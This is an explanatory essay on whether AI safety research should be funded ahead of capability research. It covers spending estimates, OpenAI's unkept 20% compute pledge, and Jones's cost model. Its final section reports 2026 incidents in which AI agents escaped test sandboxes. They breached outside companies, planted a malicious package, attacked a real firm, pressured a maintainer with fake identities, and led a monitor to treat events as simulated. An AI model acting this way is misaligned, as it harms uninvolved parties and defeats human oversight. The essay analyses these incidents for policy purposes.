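# Funding AI safety research ahead of capability research, and how rival firms can share safety work

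## Safety research, capability research and what each receives

Capability research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. Safety research tries to make them less likely to cause serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do a good deal of both. They are called "frontier developers" because they train the most capable models, and each employs safety researchers alongside the teams that build its products. Universities, charities and government institutes also work on safety.

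This arrangement raises two policy questions. The first is whether safety research should have first claim on money, staff and computing power, or at least a guaranteed large share of them, a policy known as safety-first funding. The second is whether rival companies can work together on safety without giving away their competitive advantages. Understanding either question requires some idea of what counts as safety research and how much funding it now receives.

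### The terms

Testing whether a model will give usable instructions for making a nerve agent is safety research, while finding a way to train a model to solve harder mathematics problems on the same chips is capability research. Alignment is the part of safety research that aims to make systems pursue what people intend, for example by training a coding agent to report that its program failed a test rather than rewrite the test so that the program passes.

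In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. If a model helps a criminal write malicious software that locks a hospital's records, the hospital bears a cost that the developer does not pay. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using, such as a published method for detecting that a model is concealing its reasoning. A spillover is the benefit that one firm's research brings to other firms that did not pay for it. For example, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system on people's choices between two behaviours, and rival companies later used it to build chatbots.

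Economists expect firms to underinvest in an activity when one firm bears the costs and the benefits go largely to others. This is the basic case for funding safety research from outside the firms. It also explains why sharing is awkward, since a firm that shares its work deliberately increases the benefit to others. Pre-competitive collaboration is joint work by rivals on a shared problem, at a stage or on a subject where they do not compete for customers. For example, developers might agree on one format for warning each other that someone is trying to extract weapons instructions from their models. The worry in any such scheme is leakage, the part of the shared work that helps a rival compete, such as details of how a model was trained.

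### Where the line is unclear

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found no widely accepted standard for what qualifies as AI safety research, so it had to write its own definition before it could count papers. Three kinds of work show why the lack of a standard is a practical problem.

Training a model to follow instructions is alignment in the literal sense, because the system does more of what its user means. It also turns a raw text predictor into a product people will pay for. A company that counts all of this work as safety can report a large safety effort while doing only what a purely commercial rival would also do.

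Product moderation also serves both commercial and safety purposes. A filter that stops a chatbot from producing slurs protects the brand, and engineers can adapt it to block requests for help with a pathogen. Securing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, keeps thieves from misusing them and protects the company's most valuable trade secret. Funders disagree on whether to report security separately. The largest philanthropic funder reports technical safety, security and training programmes for new researchers as one figure.

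One way to separate safety research from capability research is to ask whether the company would have paid for a project even with no concern about serious harm. This is probably the right test for estimating what a subsidy or a quota would add. But budgets don't show why a company funded a project or what it would have done otherwise, so every figure below depends on where someone chose to draw the line between the two categories, and those choices differ.

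### Money

Philanthropy is the best-documented source of funding for safety research. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest kept by a small grant-making platform, lists what each large funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. The entries total about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are rough. Some funders give through one another, so a little of the money is counted twice, and Manifund describes many entries as best guesses from public information.

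More than half of the 2026 sum comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports funding for technical safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. The organisation committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

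These sums are commitments, and money committed in 2026 may pay salaries in 2028. Coefficient Giving's $68 million for the research group Epoch AI covers three years, and its grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two. Safety researchers will spend well under $1.85 billion in 2026.

The second-largest entry for 2026, and the least certain, is the $250 million that Manifund expects from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes protection against biological and cyber attacks as well as model safety. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is next and aims for $200 million, up from about $60 million in 2025.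 The Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, went from $35 million to $64 million.

Annual government spending is harder to estimate, because ministries announce programmes that run for several years. Since 2023 Britain has committed roughly $159 million to its AI Security Institute and the institute's programmes, and a further $74 million to a project on mathematically guaranteed safety at its research agency ARIA. Canada has put about $36 million into a national institute and Australia about $20 million. *Safety Spending at Scale*, an online estimate of global safety spending, gives $100 million to $200 million for all governments in 2025, which is plausible if one spreads the funding for these programmes over the years they run.

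Government, corporate and charitable funding also overlap, so a careless total could count the same pound more than once. Britain's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as well as philanthropic foundations. The chipmaker Nvidia's pledge of October 2026 is also a hybrid. It provides computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The industry's own AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum manages for several frontier developers, is smaller than either, at a little over $10 million since 2023.

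Developers' in-house safety spending is the largest unknown. *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that frontier developers spent $400 million to $700 million in 2025, growing by 40 to 50% a year. If that growth held, the 2026 figure would be between $560 million and $1.05 billion. The estimate deserves little weight because no large developer reports safety spending separately in its published accounts, so there is nothing to check it against. It also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference-based training described above, much of which is ordinary product development.

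The same estimate gives a world total of $700 million to $1.25 billion for 2025, including $50 million to $100 million for dedicated academic work. Its figure for philanthropy, $150 million to $250 million, is certainly too low, because Coefficient Giving alone committed more. Replacing that figure with Manifund's $570 million raises the total to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion. Extending the estimate's own growth rates to the other categories gives a corresponding range of about $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion for 2026.

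### What the ratios divide

Writers on AI policy often summarize all this as a ratio. Published ratios of capability spending to safety spending run from about 100 to 1 up to 10,000 to 1, so the lowest and highest can hardly be measures of the same thing.

Benjamin Hilton's influential 2022 profile of AI risk for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, and put spending on capabilities in the billions. Because the capabilities figure is only an order of magnitude, the ratio could be 100 to 1 (at $5 billion) or 1,000 to 1 (at $50 billion). Both ratios also use a safety total from before most of the present funders arrived.

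The choice of denominator matters even more. For 2025, a safety total of $1.3 billion, near the middle of the corrected range, can be divided by any of three commonly used denominators.

The narrowest denominator is research spending. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2025 that OpenAI had spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, or about $13.4 billion at an annual rate. Developers do not publish a combined figure, but if four of them each spent at that rate, the total would be about $54 billion a year. A broader denominator is spending on building and equipping data centres. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the capital spending of those four companies at about $410 billion in 2025. The broadest denominator is all spending on AI, including phones and laptops with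 AI features, which the market research firm Gartner forecast in September 2025 at nearly $1.5 trillion for the year.

| Denominator, 2025 | Amount | Ratio to all safety spending ($1.3bn) | Ratio to philanthropy alone ($0.57bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at four developers of OpenAI's size (assumed) | $54bn | about 40 to 1 | about 95 to 1 |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $410bn | about 315 to 1 | about 720 to 1 |
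| All AI spending worldwide | $1,500bn | about 1,150 to 1 | about 2,600 to 1 |

Figures from a single year can therefore support any ratio between 40 to 1 and 2,600 to 1. A ratio of 10,000 to 1 is too high even with the broadest measure of AI spending, because it would require total safety funding of only $150 million, and Coefficient Giving alone exceeded that in 2024. Someone could still defend the figure by counting only a narrow kind of safety work, such as research on loss of control, but they would have to say so.

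The companies plan to spend much more on construction in 2026. Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), reported plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of up to $740 billion. That is roughly 220 to 280 times safety spending of $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion, a slightly lower ratio than in 2025. Safety funding has grown faster than construction spending, though it started from a tiny base and much of the increase consists of commitments that grantees have yet to spend.

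Capital spending is a poor measure of capability research. Most of those buildings will serve customers, some of Amazon's money goes on warehouses, and safety researchers run their experiments in data centres too. Research budgets are a better comparison because proposals for safety-first funding, such as a one-third share for safety, apply to those budgets. On the assumptions above, in-house safety work came to around 1% of frontier developers' research spending in 2025. The true figure could easily be double or half that, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near a third unless developers count instruction-following and moderation as safety.

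### Staff

Headcounts avoid some of these problems but have others. The most widely used come from Stephen McAleese, an independent researcher who estimates the number of full-time safety staff at each organisation on a list. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated that there were about 300 technical researchers and 100 people in policy and other non-technical roles. Its successor, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, gives about 600 technical and 500 non-technical. The total grew by about 40% a year, and most of the added people were in non-technical roles.

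Dividing the $1.3 billion for 2025 by 1,100 people gives nearly $1.2 million each. That figure is possible because computing time is expensive and frontier developers pay very well, but it suggests that the funding estimates include work by people left out of the headcount. At the scale of a single organisation, the independent laboratory FAR.AI used its 2025 funding commitments to plan an expansion from 15 researchers to more than 30, along with fellowships, workshops and a new governance division, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

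Capability researchers are much harder to count than safety researchers. Nobody keeps a list of capability organisations, because almost every technology company and computer science department would be on it. Comparisons of the two workforces usually use a careful count of safety researchers and a guess at the number of capability researchers.

### Publications

Safety papers are easier to count than safety researchers, but the counts still differ by a factor of four. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses machine learning to search a very large collection of academic literature for articles that fit a deliberately broad definition of safety. It published its first results in 2024 in *The state of global AI safety research*. Its update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or some 2% of all AI research. Annual output more than quadrupled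 over that period, but the share stayed small because the rest of AI research was growing too. Safety articles averaged 28 citations each, compared with 16 for AI articles overall.

Newer country figures in ETO's *AI safety* data cover 2019 to 2024. American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles and Chinese organisations to 6,772, but Chinese output grew by 365% and American output by 66%. The data exclude articles published only in Chinese, so the gap in totals is probably narrower than it looks.

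*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, covers a more selective set of papers, the 55,794 accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model read each title and abstract and sorted the papers into safety, general capabilities and two neighbouring classes (truthfulness and reliability, and ethics and fairness). Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The share is larger than ETO's despite a narrower definition of safety, but ETO measures safety papers against the whole AI literature, which includes much applied work, and its data stop in 2023, just before the steepest growth at the conferences.

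In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, the analysis found such a link for only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it could retrieve. Most of the growth in safety papers has come from researchers whom no list of safety organisations would include, so headcounts like McAleese's miss many people who do some safety work. Counts of conference papers also miss some safety work. The classifier found just nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, although safety organisations give the subject a lot of attention. Much of that work appears in reports and blog posts.

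Safety's share of a company's papers will tend to overstate its share of the company's work, because a frontier developer has good reason to publish a safety result and equally good reason to keep a capability result to itself. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* classified the published output of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title, but its OpenAI and Anthropic data come from company blogs and its DeepMind data from an index of papers. Because blog posts and indexed papers are different kinds of publication, the analysis includes a warning to discount the differences between the companies.

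### Computing power and OpenAI's 20% pledge

Computing power is the scarcest input at a frontier developer, and only one developer has made a prominent public promise about how much of it will go to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

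The sentence leaves the size of the commitment unclear. "Secured to date" fixes the base at July 2023, but OpenAI kept adding chips after that. If its capacity doubled each year, a promise of a fifth of the 2023 capacity every year would give safety 20% of the company's computing power in the first year and 2.5% in the fourth. If the fifth were instead spread over four years, the share would start at 5% and end near 0.6%. OpenAI also left open whose work would count. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem and added that many other teams would contribute.

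According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the team never learned which reading was right. Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all said it received nothing close to 20% of the 2023 base. It got an ordinary allocation, which the company reset every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity between budget rounds. Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman returned within days. Another said the problem was there from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

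In a 2026 New Yorker investigation, as reported by Tech Brew, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually received between 1 and 2% of OpenAI's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members elsewhere in the company. There is a respectable case for moving them. Holmes's *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* reported that OpenAI said it was folding the researchers into its wider research arm. Safety staff who sit with the people training a model may well have more influence on it than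 a separate group does. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise argued for close testing of models under development over theoretical work on future ones. But integration also removes the only unit whose share anyone could have measured. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person in all areas, had left.

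There is strong evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to the team, since there are many sources and Leike spoke on the record. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, because four years had not passed and other teams' work might have counted. That ambiguity is arguably the more useful lesson for anyone drafting a funding commitment. To be checkable, a commitment would have to state what the promised share is calculated from, what period it covers, which work counts and who checks.

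### What developers disclose now

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in the company's own rules. It stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security for its research systems, wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and more alignment research.

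*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI said it would not pass this on to customers. This is an alignment tax, the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. It is separate from OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to research into unsolved problems, because the monitoring is a running cost on part of the company's operations and does not fund research. OpenAI has not said how much of its work the monitoring covers, so the monitoring's share of its total computing power is unclear. The company also gave no percentage for the researchers and chips it was moving into alignment.

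Frontier developers publish a good deal about safety, including research papers, test results for new models, and the rules under which they say they would halt a release. They don't publish the share of their research budget, research staff or computing power that goes to safety. Full accounts would be of limited help, because so much work serves both safety and capability. When engineers train a model on human preferences, run it against a set of dangerous requests and fix what they find, the cost of the safety part depends on an accountant's judgement, and two honest companies could report very different shares for identical work. A percentage also wouldn't show the quality of the computing power. If the Superalignment researcher was right about the old cluster, the 1 to 2% that the team received was worth less than the same share of newer chips, and only someone inside the company could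 have known.

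## The case for funding safety first

Only a small share of AI research goes to safety. Supporters of safety-first funding think this share is much too small, and they have four main arguments. These are worth separating because someone can accept one and reject another, and they support different policies. For instance, the argument from externalities supports funding safety research from outside the companies, while the argument from the slowness of research supports starting early, whoever pays.

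### Costs and benefits that fall on others

A developer that causes a disaster can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion, because the company would go bankrupt before it could pay for all the damage. Spending $50 billion to remove the risk would therefore benefit society but cost the shareholders more than it saved them.

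Spillovers from safety research add to the shortfall, pushing safety spending further below the level that would be best for everyone. This is the argument for having governments or donors make up the difference, or having governments require the companies to do so.

The best-known statement of the wider position is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors include several of the most cited researchers in AI. They warn that companies, militaries and governments may cut corners on safety to get ahead, "leaving society to deal with the consequences". Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls the slow progress of methods for checking AI systems a "market failure". It argues that philanthropy is too limited to correct this but that federal funding could, as it did for biomedical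 research through the National Institutes of Health.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary restraint weakens under competition. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. Its grades deserve some caution because it campaigns for stricter control of AI, but anyone can compare the companies' current commitments with their earlier ones.

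The reasoning is standard economics and hard to dispute in outline, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall in safety funding is. The shortfall should be small for moderation and security, which also serve a company's commercial interests, and large for research on how a future system might escape human control, because customers won't notice that work.

### The order in which technologies arrive

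In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) explains the reasoning. If science continues, people will probably build most of the important technologies that are possible, so it is rarely realistic to prevent a dangerous one forever. But funders and governments can influence when each one arrives. If a protective technology arrives after the danger it guards against, people have no defence in the interval. Money should therefore go to the protective technology first, even if both will eventually exist.

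In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors turned this into a general principle for governments and research funders, called differential technology development. They distinguished three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less harmful, as alignment methods would for AI. Defensive technologies protect people from its effects, as tools that find and repair software flaws do against AI-assisted hacking. Substitutes provide the same benefit at lower risk. For example, a laboratory might replace a general-purpose agent with a program that can only design proteins. This version is easier to act on than Bostrom's because a funder can advance a defence or a substitute without having to slow any other technology.

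Recent proposals attach conditions to funding safety first. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests setting risk thresholds for the automation of AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would encourage them to move resources from the risky research into making it safer, or into spreading the use of existing AI. IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The letter did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, goes further and proposes that the United States and China agree to pause frontier research temporarily while the industry works on safety, according to Semafor.

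Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models the argument about order mathematically. In the model, a developer gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At that rate, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. The risk of losing control grows with each month spent at a given level of capability and with each increase in capability. Safety research reduces all later risk, so knowledge gained in the third month protects the developer for much longer than knowledge gained in the fifteenth.

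In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if policy doesn't change. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51%, and customers lose about two months' worth of service. In a milder scenario, the same policy lowers the chance from 25% to 14%. In both scenarios, it roughly halves the accumulated risk. These numbers depend on assumptions about risk that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the value of acting early but don't estimate the actual danger.

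In Gan's baseline, taking resources for safety research from customers does less harm than taking them from capability research, because delaying better models also hurts customers. Once capability research uses more than about 64% of a developer's computing power, it becomes the better source. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. On those figures, the resources should come from capability research. The cut would also slow that research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that the pace of research varies with the square root of its computing power, so halving the computing power slows research by about 29%.

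### Returns in a smaller field

In 2014, an AI safety researcher could still be working alone and self-funded. Bill Hibbard complained in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that research on avoiding harm from AI received much less money than the rest of the field. He noted that the main organisation working on the general problem relied largely on donations, and that his pension supported his own research.

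The argument from neglect is that an extra dollar will do more good in safety research than in capability research because safety research is far smaller. Researchers tend to take up the most promising problems first, so each further dollar in a field achieves less than the one before. More of the promising problems in safety should therefore still be open, and the argument holds if they are about as important and tractable as those in capability research. Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that there has been "comparatively little work" on many safety problems, so more research may make progress.

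If every doubling of a field's budget produces the same amount of progress, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what the field already spends. The 2025 estimates are $1.3 billion for safety and $54 billion for research at four large developers, so an extra $100 million would raise safety spending by nearly 8% or capability spending by about 0.2%. Choosing between them still requires a judgement about the value of each, but a given percentage increase in capability research would have to be worth about 40 times as much as the same increase in safety research to be the better use of the money.

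This argument weakens as safety funding grows. Safety spending has probably at least doubled since 2025, so by the same rule an extra dollar of it now does at most half as much as it did then. Safety research still has a large advantage over capability research, but a much smaller one than when Hibbard was writing.

### Time that money cannot replace

More money cannot speed up some kinds of research. Finding out whether a training method keeps a model honest through a year of use takes a year, and any experiment that depends on the answer has to wait for it. If dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, funding that starts only after the danger is obvious will come too late for this work. Funders should therefore pay for it before they can be sure they need it.

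Bengio and colleagues argue that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They compare AI with climate change, which took decades to acknowledge and confront, and say that for AI decades could be too long. They add that developers can advance capabilities by training bigger models with more computing power, but many safety problems need new ideas and dedicated work.

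How far this holds in 2026 is uncertain, because AI agents now do a growing share of research. If they can speed up safety research as much as capability research, a late start matters less, at least for the parts that don't depend on people, institutions or long observation. The argument can also weaken requests for more money, because if safety research lacks time, slowing capability research may help more than a larger budget. Gan's model gives that result when much safety progress happens without dedicated computing power. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from its own security failures and now supports pacing frontier development to give safety research time to keep up.

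### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

None of the four arguments shows how much to spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work out an amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from the value that US agencies put on preventing a death when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American economic output per head (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

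The model has a typical person divide income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. The person chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*, where *c* + *x* = *y*

The first term is the satisfaction from consumption now. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, *β* discounts it because it lies in the future, and *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises. Spending should increase until the last dollar does as much good by lowering *δ* as it would if consumed.

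The main inputs in Jones's baseline are these:

- The chance of extinction is 1% if nobody spends anything, and it comes once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending equal to one whole year of GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- The life of a typical American is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption.
- Future generations count for nothing.

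With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones then varied the inputs one at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year of GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
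| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as much as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges around the baseline. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. The runs that gave zero combined a small risk with spending that did little to reduce it. The result depends mainly on the size of the risk and how effectively spending reduces it.

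Jones gives a rough formula that can be worked out by hand. In one case, the risk is 0.5% and half of it can be removed. After ten years, and with discounting, the rest of a typical life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so removing half the risk is worth 0.3 years of GDP (120 × 0.5% × 0.5). The formula then subtracts 0.2 to allow for imperfect spending (1 divided by the effectiveness of 0.5 times 10 years). That leaves 0.1, or 10% of GDP a year, fairly close to the full solution of 8.3%.

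However, the model seems to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 version. In the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. That spending can't be optimal, because it costs four times what it is worth. The likely cause is that the model includes the effect of ten years of spending but only one year's cost. With all ten years of cost included, optimal spending in the baseline falls to zero. The 15.8% is then optimal for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% for a risk of 5%. The abstract of the published chapter, as Jones gives it, still says that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

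The correction makes the size of the risk matter even more. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Applying those estimates to the coming decade gives roughly the spending Jones recommends, although the survey did not ask about that decade alone. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% would need a different argument for spending that much.

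In practice, funders are deciding whether to spend another $1 billion on AI safety. Nobody is proposing to spend 8% of American GDP, which would be about $2.3 trillion a year. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline implies that the first billion lowers it by only about 1 in 8 million, but that figure assumes that the first dollar is not much more useful than one spent after several trillion. If returns are much higher while the field is small, which is the premise of the argument from neglect, the next few billion could easily be worth spending even though 8% of GDP would be a waste. Nobody can measure a change of 1 in 3.4 million, however, so the calculation shows only how small a reduction in risk would justify the spending.

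Jones's model also leaves out the argument from time. It treats a dollar spent in the ninth year as equal to one spent in the first, so a longer period only lowers the annual spending needed for the same total effort.

### A third of research budgets

The most prominent numerical target comes from Bengio and colleagues, who call on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This includes work on alignment, tests for dangerous capabilities, methods for reducing bias, and defences against attacks that use AI.

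The paper gives no calculation for the figure. It introduces the figure with the words "Given the stakes", says that it would be comparable to funding for capabilities, and cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda from 2021. The comparison is a little odd, since a third of a budget would match capability research only if capability research also got about a third and something else got the rest. The figure is best read as a judgement by eminent researchers that safety should be one of the main things a developer does.

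A third of the $54 billion assumed for four large developers in 2025 is $18 billion, at least 25 times what frontier developers are thought to have spent on safety in-house that year. No developer or public funder appears to have adopted the one-third target. OpenAI came closest in 2023, when it promised a fifth of its computing power to safety, but it reportedly did not keep that promise. The AI Futures Project now proposes that developers reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety research whose results others can inspect.

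### The 2026 incidents: is safety behind?

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI agents had entered external computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Supporters of safety-first funding see the incidents as evidence that developers are building AI systems faster than they are learning to control them. Many security specialists, however, see them as ordinary engineering failures.

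The series began in July, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face. They had escaped through an unknown flaw in their test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym, according to Fortune (2026). They also got into an account at another service and the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the test could continue. The Stack, citing the Financial Times, reports that earlier tests had shown models could escape, and that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach might lead to such an incident.

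Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four cases, all in exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions told each model to find hidden text on a target machine and said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target.

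The UK's AI Security Institute reported a third kind of case. An agent trying to get malicious code into an open-source project created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone (quoted in Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

There is considerable support for blaming engineering. The testers had deliberately turned off the usual safeguards, and the models were following instructions to break into things. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs a security company, describes "preventable security mistakes" and rejects talk of "autonomous rebellion". McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argues that the OpenAI case was mainly about containment and that 30-year-old security practices still determine how such cases end.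 People who build hacking agents had also seen this before. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin recalls an agent that tried to break out of a basic exercise because it thought the answer might be on the system outside. Armadin learned to add rules to prevent this.

One test of the two readings is whether the models would have behaved well had they known that their targets were real. If so, the fault lay with the people who set up the tests. Anthropic took this view at first, describing its incidents in July as closer to operational failures. It then replayed the Mythos 5 case from various points, with increasingly clear signs that the internet was real. The model became more willing to admit that it might be doing harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the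 replay included hints that nobody had authorised the attack. By September Anthropic had concluded that its models were misaligned in two ways, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and pursuing the task recklessly.

Bad engineering is therefore only part of the explanation. Anthropic still believes, probably correctly, that proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents. But poor isolation does not explain the British case, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the testers gave the model internet access on purpose. It also does not explain why Anthropic's checks before release failed to warn of misbehaviour this serious. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems, when tested on the Mythos 5 records, missed the incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation.

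The incidents are good evidence that safety was behind capability in mid-2026, both in containing models and in predicting their behavior. They are weaker evidence that a shortage of research money was the reason. OpenAI had an alert weeks in advance, and its staff let the test run. Isolating a test network requires competent engineers and a manager willing to delay a test, and much of the work needs no new science. Alignment research seems to have helped where Anthropic applied it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training explain at least part of the improvement, but it is cautious about the comparison because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

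## Three objections to funding safety first

Opponents of safety-first funding can argue from the 2026 incidents that developers make AI safer by building strong systems and fixing what goes wrong, so holding back capability research would hold back safety too. Anthropic learned how Claude Mythos 5 explains away evidence of harm only because it had built and used the model. Other opponents worry about what would be lost through a delay, or doubt that funding can improve safety much.

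### Learning safety by building strong models

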